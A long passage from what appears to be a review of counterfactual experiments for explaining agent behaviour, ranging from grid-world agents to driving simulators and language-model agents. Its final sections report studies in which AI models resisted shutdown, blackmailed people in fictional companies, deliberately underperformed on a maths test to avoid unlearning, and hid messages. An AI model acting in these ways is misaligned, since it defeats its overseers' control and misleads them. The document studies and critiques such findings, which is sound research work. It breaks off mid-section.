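| Situation | What the agent does | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seen on the left | goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Reward seen on the right | goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Reward placed on the left | goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
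| Reward placed on the right | goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to grass | goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Floor set to sand | goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The report's text pairs sand with the left in agent A's training, but these results fit the opposite pairing. One of them presumably has the labels reversed, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Agent B nearly always finds the reward, while agent A finds it about half the time. When the reward is on the left, agent A goes left with probability 0.536. When the reward is on the right, it goes right with probability 0.473, and so still goes left with probability 0.527. Moving the reward from right to left therefore raises agent A's probability of going left by only 0.009, compared with 0.992 for agent B.

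The floor has the reverse pattern. Changing it from sand to grass raises agent A's probability of going left from 0.013 to 0.996, but agent B's only from 0.503 to 0.515. This is much stronger evidence than AutoExp's searches provide, because the analyst tested two named hypotheses, each with a control, and included an agent for which the result should differ.

### The other five cases

In another T-shaped maze, a tile at the start indicates which way to turn at the end. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so it needs some way to keep track of the direction. It could use internal memory, or it could walk along the left or right wall as soon as it sees the tile and later turn towards whichever wall is beside it. Déletang and colleagues tested which strategy the agent used by pushing it across to the opposite wall halfway along.

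Before the push, an agent with internal memory and one without it both chose the correct end in at least 97% of runs. After the push, the agent with memory was still correct with probability 0.996, but the probability for the agent without memory fell to 0.107 when the tile was grass and 0.004 when it was sand. The agent without memory had been relying on its position in place of memory, which nobody could have discovered by observing only its successful runs.

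**Generalisation.** Two agents learned to collect a reward in a square room. During training, the reward could be anywhere for agent A, but only in the southern part for agent B. With the reward in the south, both nearly always succeeded. The experimenters then moved it:

| Reward placed in the | Agent A collects it | Agent B collects it |
|---|---|---|
| south | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| west | 0.988 | 0.711 |
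| east | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| north | 0.985 | 0.230 |

Déletang and colleagues observe that agent B performs worse as the reward moves away from the south. Distance alone can't explain this, since east and west are equally far from the south but agent B's performance differs by 20 percentage points between them. Dividing the room into smaller areas might show what else matters.

**Counterfactuals without a rerun.** The analyst has a single recording of an unknown agent, which went through the open right-hand gate and took a red reward instead of a green one. The analyst wants to know whether it would have taken the red one if the left-hand gate had been open. The analyst can't rerun this agent, but can train others that prefer red or green and use them to build a model.

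Suppose the two types are equally common and each takes its preferred colour 99% of the time. An analyst who sees the agent take red should be 99% sure that it prefers red. The probability that it would also have taken red behind the other gate is then 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. This prediction is sensible if the agent belongs to one of the two types, but the model can't represent an agent that simply takes whichever reward is nearer.

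Two agents, red and blue, step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random and the other copies it. An observer can't tell which one is copying, because their steps match either way. To find out, the analyst forces red to step left and sees what blue does.

If copying is perfect and each agent is equally likely to be the leader, a blue step to the right proves that blue leads, because blue isn't copying. A blue step to the left is weaker evidence, because blue would do that half the time even if it were the leader. It raises the probability that red leads from 1/2 to 2/3. If blue follows red through five forced steps in a row, the probability reaches 32/33, or about 97%.

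**Causal pathways.** In the last case, a reward is behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key opens the door. One agent fetches the key mainly when the door is closed, while another fetches it whether or not it needs to. The analyst wants to know how the door, the key and the reward are connected for each agent.

In an idealised version, suppose the door is closed half the time and the first agent fetches the key only then. It always gets the reward, with or without the key, so to an analyst who only watches, the key appears to make no difference. But if the analyst prevents the agent from taking the key, it fails whenever the door is closed, and its success rate drops to 50%. The door is a confounder because it determines both whether the agent takes the key and whether the agent needs it. Recordings of the agent that always takes the key contain hardly any runs without it, so only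 an intervention can show what would happen if the agent didn't take it.

### What limits the method

Déletang and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Showing that an agent isn't using the intended cue can be much easier than finding out what it uses instead. Testing every situation an agent might meet is usually impossible, so the analyst has to sort them into groups, and the first grouping may be crude. The work is also slow.

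The six cases are small grid worlds with a handful of variables, and the experimenters chose or trained most of the agents to differ in a known way. They are good demonstrations, but they give little evidence of how often an analyst would succeed with a complicated agent and no idea what to look for. Later causal work by Google DeepMind (2022) used experiments for a different problem, assessing whether a system contains an agent at all. These experiments check whether the system's behaviour adapts when its actions have different effects on the world.

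The causal model can test only the variables that someone puts into it. If nobody had thought of the floor, the maze experiment would have shown that agent A wasn't following the reward, but not what it was following instead.

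## Who chooses the experiments: a person, a program or a language model

AutoExp picks its own edits, but its user decides what it can find by writing the tests for the two outcomes, shortening the list of variables and adding composite ones. The user then reads the answers and repeats the process. In one later system, an expert sets ranges and a program draws experiments from them. In another, a language model chooses every experiment and then writes the explanation.

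### What a person adds to the search

Tosch made several rounds of changes before her five-minute search on StayAliveJitter. She added the distance between ball and paddle, reversed the question and cut the list of variables to 14.

Besides saving time, this kind of steering can make the answers more relevant. A reader can use an explanation like "the ball was too far away", but not one like "brick 104 was too narrow".

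However, a search over 14 variables can only return one of those 14. If someone puts distance on a short list because they suspect it matters, the search returning it is only limited evidence that they were right. Shortening the list can also remove useful warnings. Changing brick colours seemed to turn misses into hits, probably because the agent's randomness wasn't fixed. A search that left out brick colours would have had the same problem without this sign of it.

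Rewording the question makes a lucky result more likely, just as trying more edits does. Fresh runs guard against this, as long as the person doesn't reword the question again after seeing the new results.

Tosch wanted users to state which variables they left out. Users could also record the questions they abandoned, write down the answer they expect, and include a few variables that can't matter. If the program reports that one of these variables does matter, something is wrong with the experiment.

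### Did the car mean to hit the pedestrian?

An investigator's choices matter even more when the answer could decide who is to blame. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) considers a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The investigator wants to know whether the car drove as if it was trying to hit them.

The method uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the street, the car's actions in each, and the probability of every next state. For any state, a program calculates three probabilities of a collision. P(max) is the highest that any driver could achieve from there, P(min) is the lowest, and P(car) is the probability under the car's own policy. Two measures follow:

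agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = (P(car) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

Suppose the most determined driver would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.8, the most careful with probability 0.2, and this car with probability 0.65. The agency is 0.6 and the intention quotient is 0.75, so the car is three-quarters of the way from the most careful driver to the most determined one. If the two extremes were 0.50 and 0.52, even a quotient of 1 would mean little, because no driver could have changed the outcome much.

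The program averages the agency over a whole sequence of states. It also averages the quotient, giving more weight to states with more agency. The investigator can exclude unrealistic drivers from the comparison, such as one that stops when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

If the agency is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. In all other cases, he considers the evidence insufficient. He calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary.

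In Cano Córdoba's example, a car approaches a crossing on a 60-metre street. A parked truck hides a pedestrian, and a puddle makes the road slippery. He programmed the car to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The recorded crash has a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, so it can't settle the question. The investigator needs similar crashes in which the car had more control.

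### Three ways to choose similar crashes

Cano Córdoba describes three ways to generate these counterfactuals, each of which needs less from an expert than the one before:

- **The expert asks the questions.** What if the car had been going more slowly, the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or the road had been dry? Someone translates each question into a new sequence of states.
- **The expert sorts the variables.** Those that make up the events, such as positions and speeds, keep their recorded values. Background conditions, such as the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution, can vary within set ranges, and the program draws values from them.
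- **The program uses a measure of distance between states.** It accepts any sequence that stays close to the original at every step. It can calculate distances from the model itself, but this is slow, and users may find it hard to see why two states count as close.

In the second and third methods, every new sequence must be possible under the model's rules and must end in a collision. The program goes through the states in the new sequence and calculates how likely the car's policy would be to cause a collision from each state. Unlike an agent after one of AutoExp's edits, the car doesn't drive again.

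Cano Córdoba tested the second method. The program varied where the puddle began and ended, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck blocked the view. It added five crashes at a time:

| Crashes analysed, including the original | Intention quotient | Agency | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | – |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
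| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

Except for the first row, these are averages over five runs. With 20 counterfactuals, both measures reach their thresholds and the program reports evidence of intention. The first five counterfactuals have an average agency of about 0.36, and each later group of five averages about 0.57. This is odd because the thesis describes uniform draws from fixed ranges, which should give every group roughly the same average.

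The same procedure separated three hand-written drivers:

| Driver | Crashes analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

These results match how Cano Córdoba designed the drivers. But with an upper threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.75, the reckless driver's 0.53 would count as intentional, so an investigator who had already seen that number could set the threshold to get the verdict they wanted. Cano Córdoba suggests different thresholds for different standards of proof, such as those of criminal and civil courts, and says that everyone involved should ideally agree on them beforehand.

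The definition of a collision matters just as much. As printed, it covers any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it, so a pedestrian 50 metres ahead but roughly in line with the car would count as hit. The "or" is presumably a misprint for "and".

We also can't tell from a high quotient what the agent believed. In one of Cano Córdoba's examples, a car misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and speeds up in slow zones. It would appear to speed on purpose, although it is trying to obey the limit. He accepts this limitation because the danger to other road users is the same either way.

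His method isn't ready for a true black box, because it needs the car's policy as a table of actions for the states in the model. To apply it to a neural network, someone would first have to record what the network does in the relevant states. He leaves testing with people to future work, so it is unknown whether the quotient matches what people would call intention.

### A language model that questions a simulator

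Even the most automatic of these methods needs someone to define the goal and decide how close a sequence must be to the original. AXIS, short for Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation, starts from an ordinary question, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, have a language model pick the experiments. It can give a driving simulator four commands:

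| Command | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| `add` | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and destination |
| `remove` | Deletes a vehicle from the start of the run |
| `whatif` | Makes a vehicle carry out a named manoeuvre from a given moment |
| `what` | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given moment |

The first two commands change the surroundings of the vehicle in question, as AutoExp does. `whatif` also does this when it forces another vehicle to act. When it forces the vehicle in question to act, it instead shows what would have happened if that vehicle had chosen differently.

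The procedure is:

1. A program turns the recorded drive into text. It lists positions and speeds at regular intervals, and names each vehicle's manoeuvres with their start and end times, for example "give way" from step 73 to step 120.
2. The language model reads this text and the user's question, then chooses one command or replies that it has enough information.
3. The simulator goes to the chosen moment, makes the change and runs on. The other vehicles plan their own routes as usual.
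4. The program turns the new run into text and adds the vehicle's rewards, such as a score for reaching its destination quickly and penalties for jolts and sharp steering.
5. The language model writes a provisional explanation and returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds.
6. It writes a final explanation from everything it has seen.

The simulator must contain the vehicles' policies or good approximations of them, but the language model has no access to their internals. Naming the manoeuvres helps because language models handle long lists of steering angles badly. Even with named manoeuvres, models with up to 7 billion parameters failed, copying text from the prompt instead of proposing useful experiments.

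### One question, four commands

In the lane-change example, vehicle 0 is in the right-hand lane. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes to turn right at a junction, where vehicle 2 is waiting. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. AXIS used four commands to find out why:

| Command | Result | The language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `what(1, 40)` | Vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
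| `remove(1)` | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| `what(2, 60)` | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The second row is a proper experiment, but an imprecise one. Deleting vehicle 1 shows that it mattered, but not whether its lane change, its braking or just its presence was responsible. Making it stay in its own lane would be a more specific test. AXIS ran both experiments with DeepSeek-R1 as the language model and got the same result.

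The conclusion in the last row doesn't follow. The language model only looked at what vehicle 2 was doing, but a waiting vehicle can still influence other drivers. It should have removed vehicle 2 and checked whether vehicle 0 still changed lanes. A person might well make the same mistake, but a fixed rule could prevent it, for example one that allows the conclusion "had no influence" only after an intervention.

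The algorithm also runs each command only once. It doesn't rerun the unedited scene under new seeds or repeat a successful edit, so it can't distinguish a reliable effect from chance.

### Why people would mention vehicle 1

Many things could have prevented the lane change, such as a different road or destination, but people would usually mention vehicle 1. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) draw on a psychological theory of such choices, the *counterfactual effect size model*, in the version of the paper they presented under the same title at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. According to this theory, people imagine many situations similar to the real one and pick the cause that correlates most strongly with the outcome across them.

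Their example is a drunk driver who crashes into a tree. Suppose that a crash requires both a drunk driver and a tree. Among similar imagined drives, let 10% of drivers be drunk and 90% of roads have a tree in the way, independently of each other:

| Possible cause | Chance of a crash with it | Chance of a crash without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| Tree | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

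The numbers are invented, and the difference is a simple stand-in for the theory's measure of strength. Removing either cause would have prevented this crash, so we can't choose between them using a single counterfactual. Over many similar drives, drunkenness makes far more difference, and people would blame the driver.

AutoExp stops at the first change that works, a weakness the theory could help with. A program could test each successful change in many slightly different situations and report the change with the largest effect. The theory motivates AXIS more than it describes it, because AXIS never calculates an effect size and its language model chooses a handful of commands without sampling similar situations.

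The two versions of the paper use essentially the same procedure and report the same scores. The 2026 version adds the theory, revises the formal definition of the task and describes failures more fully. The earlier version says the language models captured the causes well, while the later one limits this claim to scenes with ordinary driving.

### Testing AXIS

The tests cover ten driving scenes with up to five vehicles. In five scenes everyone drives sensibly, in two another vehicle behaves erratically, and in three a vehicle may be hidden from view. There are 22 questions in all. Five language models answered each question twice, once through AXIS and once from the recorded drive alone, without the simulator. (Both versions list o1 among the models but give results for o4-mini.)

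No people took part. A sixth language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's description of the scene.

AXIS produces a new explanation every round, for about five rounds on average, and Gyevnár and colleagues report the one that the judge scored highest on correctness and preference combined. The baseline had only one attempt. If every explanation were equally likely to score 3 or 4, whatever its source, a single attempt would average 3.5 and the best of five would average 3.97. Most of the reported gains are no larger than this difference.

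The appendix gives each scene's average over all rounds, without this selection. Weighting those averages by the number of questions gives the last column:

| Language model | Without the simulator | AXIS, best round | AXIS, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 3.17 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.66 |

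The paper reports that AXIS improved correctness for all five models, by 7.67% to 17.83%, though the scores in its table give a range of about 7% to 21%. When scores are averaged over all rounds, the gain almost disappears for Llama and becomes a small loss for DeepSeek-R1, but it remains for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. This average is a little unfair to AXIS because early explanations are based on fewer experiments. The natural comparison would use only the final explanation, the one a user would see.

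A smaller problem of the same kind is that the researchers decided what information to put in the prompts by measuring correctness on three of the ten scenes, then included those scenes in the final test.

The judge also predicted where vehicle 0 was going and what it would do next, choosing from four options each time. The published accuracies correspond to these numbers of correct answers out of 22, shown without and then with AXIS:

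| Language model | Destination | Next manoeuvre | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 | 2.86 → 2.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 | 2.69 → 3.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 | 2.81 → 2.36 |
| o4-mini | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 | 3.19 → 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 | 3.33 → 3.37 |

The "23%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative. For GPT-4.1, it amounts to three more correct destinations. Without any explanation, the judge got about 12 of 22 right on both tasks, so the explanations written without the simulator didn't help it. AXIS helped with destinations for four of the five models. For the next manoeuvre, three models did worse with AXIS, and Llama's improvement was larger than the net gain across the five models.

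### Where the language models went wrong

In one scene, vehicle 1 slows down as if to turn, then drives straight on and collides with vehicle 0. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the language models mostly ignored such erratic driving and looked for the cause in vehicle 0's own actions. The models seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules, and never tried forcing another vehicle to break them. This assumption narrowed the experiments much as a person would by removing variables from the list, but nobody recorded the exclusion.

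The hidden vehicles caused a different problem. In one scene, vehicle 0 stops because vehicle 1 has stopped, which suggests that a car is coming from behind a building. The language models either missed this car or treated every other vehicle as hidden. An experiment could show that vehicle 0 stops only when vehicle 1 does, but the explainer still has to think of the hidden car.

More rounds didn't always help. In round seven, Llama tended to generate a question about an unrelated vehicle and then base its explanation on that result alone. Its scores fell, then mostly recovered in the next round.

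Gyevnár and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek-V3 used `remove` and `whatif` less and had the lowest correctness score. They take this as a sign that those commands help. But DeepSeek-V3 also had the lowest score without the simulator, and it gained more from AXIS than most of the other models. A better test would be to compare one language model's scores with and without `remove` and `whatif`.

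### Fluent or faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what influenced the agent. In the lane-change scene, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 0 was avoiding a conflict with vehicle 1, while o4-mini wrote that vehicle 0 was trying to keep up its speed. Both explanations read well and agree with the experiment that removed vehicle 1, so that experiment can't show which is right. Someone could test this by setting up a scene in which staying behind vehicle 1 is slow but safe, and seeing whether vehicle 0 still changes lanes.

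Unlike a language model that only reads the recording, AXIS can make claims that refer to experiments it actually ran, and a reader can check them. But the procedure doesn't ensure that the final text agrees with those runs. A stricter system could attach a run to every causal claim and delete any claim without one. It could also use the explanation to predict the results of edits that the language model hasn't tried, then run those edits to test the predictions. The judge's prediction tasks don't do this, because they cover only the original scene.

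A language model acting as judge can cheaply compare hundreds of explanations with an expert's description, applying the same instructions to each. But its scores are only as reliable as that description. For the first scene, Gyevnár and colleagues gave the judge a description in which vehicle 0 changes lanes to the left, but the vehicle moves to the right. The judge may therefore have marked down explanations that gave the correct direction.

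The judge's preferences are an even poorer guide. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances. People may not want those details, and the prompts had told the language models not to include raw data. Llama, which had been told to be brief, was affected most. The judge also made worse predictions from the longer explanations of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. People might find them tiring too, but testing this would require a study with people, which Gyevnár and colleagues name as the next step.

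### Choosing examples for a particular person

A correct explanation can be useless to someone who already knows it or lacks the background to follow it. In *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2023) choose examples based on what the user probably believes at the moment.

In their example, a delivery robot loses 1 point for every move and 3 points for crossing mud. The user doesn't know these numbers. First, the robot makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid some mud, so the user can infer that mud costs at least as much as two moves. The user might now expect the robot to avoid mud at any price. Next, the robot meets a wider stretch where the detour would take four extra moves, and drives straight through. Mud must therefore cost no more than four moves. (This assumes that the direct route crosses one patch of mud. Crossing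 two would cost 6 points, and the detour would be better.)

The second example is informative because it contradicts what the user expects. If the user had seen it first, they might have concluded that mud has no effect on the robot's choices. In earlier work, Lee and colleagues found that people struggled with highly informative examples at the start.

The program tracks the user's beliefs with a particle filter, a large collection of guesses about the penalty the user thinks each thing carries. After an example, the program raises the weight of the guesses that agree with it and lowers the weight of the others, most of all those that disagree most. It then tests the user by asking what the robot will do in a new scene. If the user answers wrongly, the program adjusts the weights again, corrects the user, and gives another example and another test. If the answer hardly fits any of the guesses,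 the program generates new, varied guesses and continues.

An earlier version treated each example as a strict rule that the user had learned permanently. It failed for users who forgot or misunderstood, because their answers contradicted rules they were supposed to know. The paper describes a planned user study of the new version but reports no results.

As it stands, this method can't explain a black-box agent, because the program has to know the robot's true costs to choose the examples. A similar loop might work with counterfactual experiments, where the program could show the user an edited scene, ask what the agent will do, and then run the agent. If the user already expects StayAlive to follow the ball, moving the ball further to the left will teach them nothing. But if they think it reacts only when the ball is close, putting the ball near the top of the screen will show them their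 mistake.

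## Explaining language-model agents in this way

An agent built on a language model works mostly with text. It reads its instructions, writes a command such as "open this file", reads the result, and continues until the task is finished. Developers usually have a record of these steps, often including reasoning that the model wrote before acting, but this record may not show why the agent acted as it did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that an agent that deletes important material may be working against its users, or it may have misunderstood them or received conflicting instructions. An experimenter can test such explanations by changing what the agent reads and running it again.

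### What takes the place of the ball and paddle

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a run as a series of steps. At each step, the model receives its instructions, a description of its tools and all earlier messages. It then chooses an action, and a tool returns a result. Shah's software can make five changes at any step:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Edit what the agent has read so far | Delete a sentence from its instructions |
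| Replace a tool's reply | Return an empty search result |
| Force an action | Make it look up an order before refunding it |
| Swap the model | Let a different model continue |
| Redraw the action | Change nothing and let the same model choose again |

The first two correspond to moving the ball or the paddle. Messages from other agents count as text the agent has read, so the experimenter can edit those too.

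However, this kind of environment has two parts that can become inconsistent: the outside world of files, databases and accounts, and the message history given to the model. If the agent reads a file at step 3 and the experimenter edits it at step 5, the history still contains the old contents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which someone removes an error from the history but leaves the damage it caused, so the agent encounters damage that its history doesn't explain. The experimenter can avoid both problems by restarting from before the agent read the file or made the error.

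Some edits to the history are very precise. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers presented the same wrong claims, word for word, either as the model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing only the label raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

### Restoring a run

A language model picks each piece of text at random from a list of weighted options. Fixing the random seed should make its choices repeatable, but often doesn't when a company hosts the model. Shah notes that even with the randomness turned down to zero, the provider's computers introduce small rounding differences when they process requests in batches. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, none of the four comparable outputs matched, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled.

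Most explanations of these agents are therefore statistical, based on how often the behaviour occurs in many original and edited runs.

The environment also has to restart correctly from a saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed rule, not a language model, chose the actions. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools' failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so every copy started the sequence from the beginning. Saving the position removed all the differences.

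Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed this mistake. Checking whether the task succeeded would also have missed it, because the final result was the same every time. In a second environment, restoring the saved database files at first had no effect, because the program was still using a copy in memory. No error appeared, as with the Amidar enemies that jump back to their places.

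### Why did the agent avoid being shut down?

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown so they could finish a set of maths problems. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves, or they might not have known which instruction mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

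The agent runs a command to get each maths problem and has to submit all its answers at the end. When it asks for the third problem, a message warns that the next request will shut the machine down. To obey, it has to make that request and lose the chance to submit its answers. The researchers varied the instructions and the timing, ran 1,000 episodes of each version, and counted how often the agent obeyed immediately:

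| Instructions | When the shutdown comes | Obeyed immediately |
|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the agent must allow it | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | During the task | 100% |
| No priority stated | After the answers are in | 100% |

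The last two rows are the most informative. The fourth gives the agent more reason to protect itself but leaves the priority clear, and the fifth removes the conflict between the task and the shutdown. An agent with a strong drive to survive should have resisted in both. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three versions, with 500 samples. (Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 0.6% for 500 runs, at 95% confidence.)

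The 7% in the first row makes the agent look more defiant than it was, because Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request as non-compliance, even when the agent saved its work or submitted early. The third version stated the priority and also told the agent to keep requesting problems, since it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from a better explanation of how to comply. Testing a version with only that instruction added would separate its effect from that of stating the priority.

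Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, up to one that put allowing the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". These reduced the resistance but didn't end it. In Google DeepMind's environment, Palisade's later clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's own, so at least part of the disagreement comes from wording. Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also found, in more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

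The edits may have done something other than remove ambiguity, since one of Palisade's versions already asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". A critic replying to Google DeepMind argued that the models may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, but give more weight to explicit orders. If so, clear orders would change the behaviour without changing the reasoning behind it.

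One of the researchers answered that an agent could resist shutdown simply because it would interrupt the task, without any general tendency to preserve itself, and that this was enough to explain the results. The critic replied that this reasoning was what worried him, because it applies to so many tasks. The two sides disagree more about whether the behavior is reassuring than about what happened. A harder test would use an agent whose goal came from training, so that no instruction could explain the conflict.

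### When the stated reason isn't the cause

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment" also varied goals and threats. The models worked as assistants in a fictional company, and some were given information that they would be replaced or that the company's aims conflicted with their own. Models from every major provider tested sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail. In a passage quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports that a threat of replacement was sometimes enough on its own to produce harmful actions, and that explicit warnings against harm didn't stop them.

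Removing the threat from the scene tests whether the threat matters. Whether the reasons a model writes down affect its decision is a separate question, which Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examined in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. They took 20 runs ending in blackmail from each of four models. For every sentence of the model's reasoning, they cut the text just before that sentence and had the model write the rest again 100 times. They then compared the outcomes when the new sentence had a different meaning with the outcomes when the original stayed:

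importance = *D*(outcomes with a different sentence ‖ outcomes with the original)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are the same.

A model often regenerates an idea after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to resample to keep an idea out, and repeated the comparison using only runs in which it never came back. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences that stated plans had more effect.

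The result for plans is partly built into the experiment, because a run that never contains a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation is more interesting, but the threat is still there after a sentence about it is deleted. In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model choose a particular wrong answer more often, and for each they picked a piece of reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then copied parts of that reasoning into runs without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. An influence can evidently shape the reasoning without being mentioned in it, so a threat might affect what a model does even if the sentences about the threat have no effect.

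Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences into the model's reasoning, such as ones that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other runs or models had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences that the model produced at that point, selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects. A handwritten thought resembles an unreachable state in a game, since the model would probably not have written it there. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby text in 24.5% of the blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences. But the two kinds changed the immediate plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%), so most of the difference in their effect on the final decision must come from which way the plan changed or from what happened later.

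This is less of a problem for instructions and files, because an agent expects other people to have written those.

### When one edit changes several things

Unlike a ball's position, which is one number, a sentence can carry several meanings. Aditya and Gerson ran into this repeatedly in *Why did my model do that*, when they edited files and messages for agents in early 2026.

In one scenario, an agent using the model Kimi K2.5 has to improve a company's pitch to investors. It finds a legal review showing that the company's main client uses its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The agent disclosed its concerns in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the review with harmless text, the agent never did. Removing only the ethically troubling content reduced disclosure to 35%, and removing several possible reasons for disclosure at once reduced it to about 3%.

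Some reasons hid others. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference at first (65% to 59%). The researchers then tried it with the main reasons for disclosure already gone, both with and without a remark that the company had misdescribed its client:

| | Remark about misdescription kept | Remark removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Neither change does much alone, but together they reduce disclosure from 18% to 3%.

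They also varied who would receive the email. The disclosure rate was 88% for the company's board, 65% for new investors, 29% for a reporter and 11% for landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the agent disclosed mainly to protect people with a financial stake. That fits most of the figures, but the recipients differ in other ways. For example, the board is part of the company, so telling it reveals nothing to outsiders. A better comparison would be between a board member with no financial stake and an outside investor with a large one.

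An edit can also fail to have its intended effect. In another scenario, DeepSeek R1 read that if it scored above 50% on a maths test, its developers would make it unlearn its skills. It deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. The researchers suspected that it thought they wanted a low score, so they added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability. The rate of underperformance fell only to 34.9%. R1's reasoning showed that it had noticed the sentence and still concluded that it should score low.

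Larger edits to the instructions and the document reduced the rate to 4.2%, and similar edits reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. An experimenter who had stopped at the first edit might have concluded that misunderstanding explained less than half of the behaviour. But the larger edits also made the threat less prominent, by surrounding it with more text or moving it to a list of past changes. Misunderstanding is probably the main cause, though testing a version that clarified the aim and kept the threat equally prominent would provide stronger evidence.

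Reading the agent's reasoning after each edit helps catch such problems. *Model Incrimination* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which investigators read the reasoning for hypotheses and then test them by changing the environment. Since nobody knows the true motive, the procedure relies on agreement between independent experiments, which need to differ enough that the same mistake wouldn't affect them all.

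### Changing twelve things independently

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, took a more systematic approach at UK AISI. They built 11 scenes in which an agent could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message. They then varied 12 features at random and independently of one another, including the agent's stated goal, threats to replace it and the date. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted this equation:

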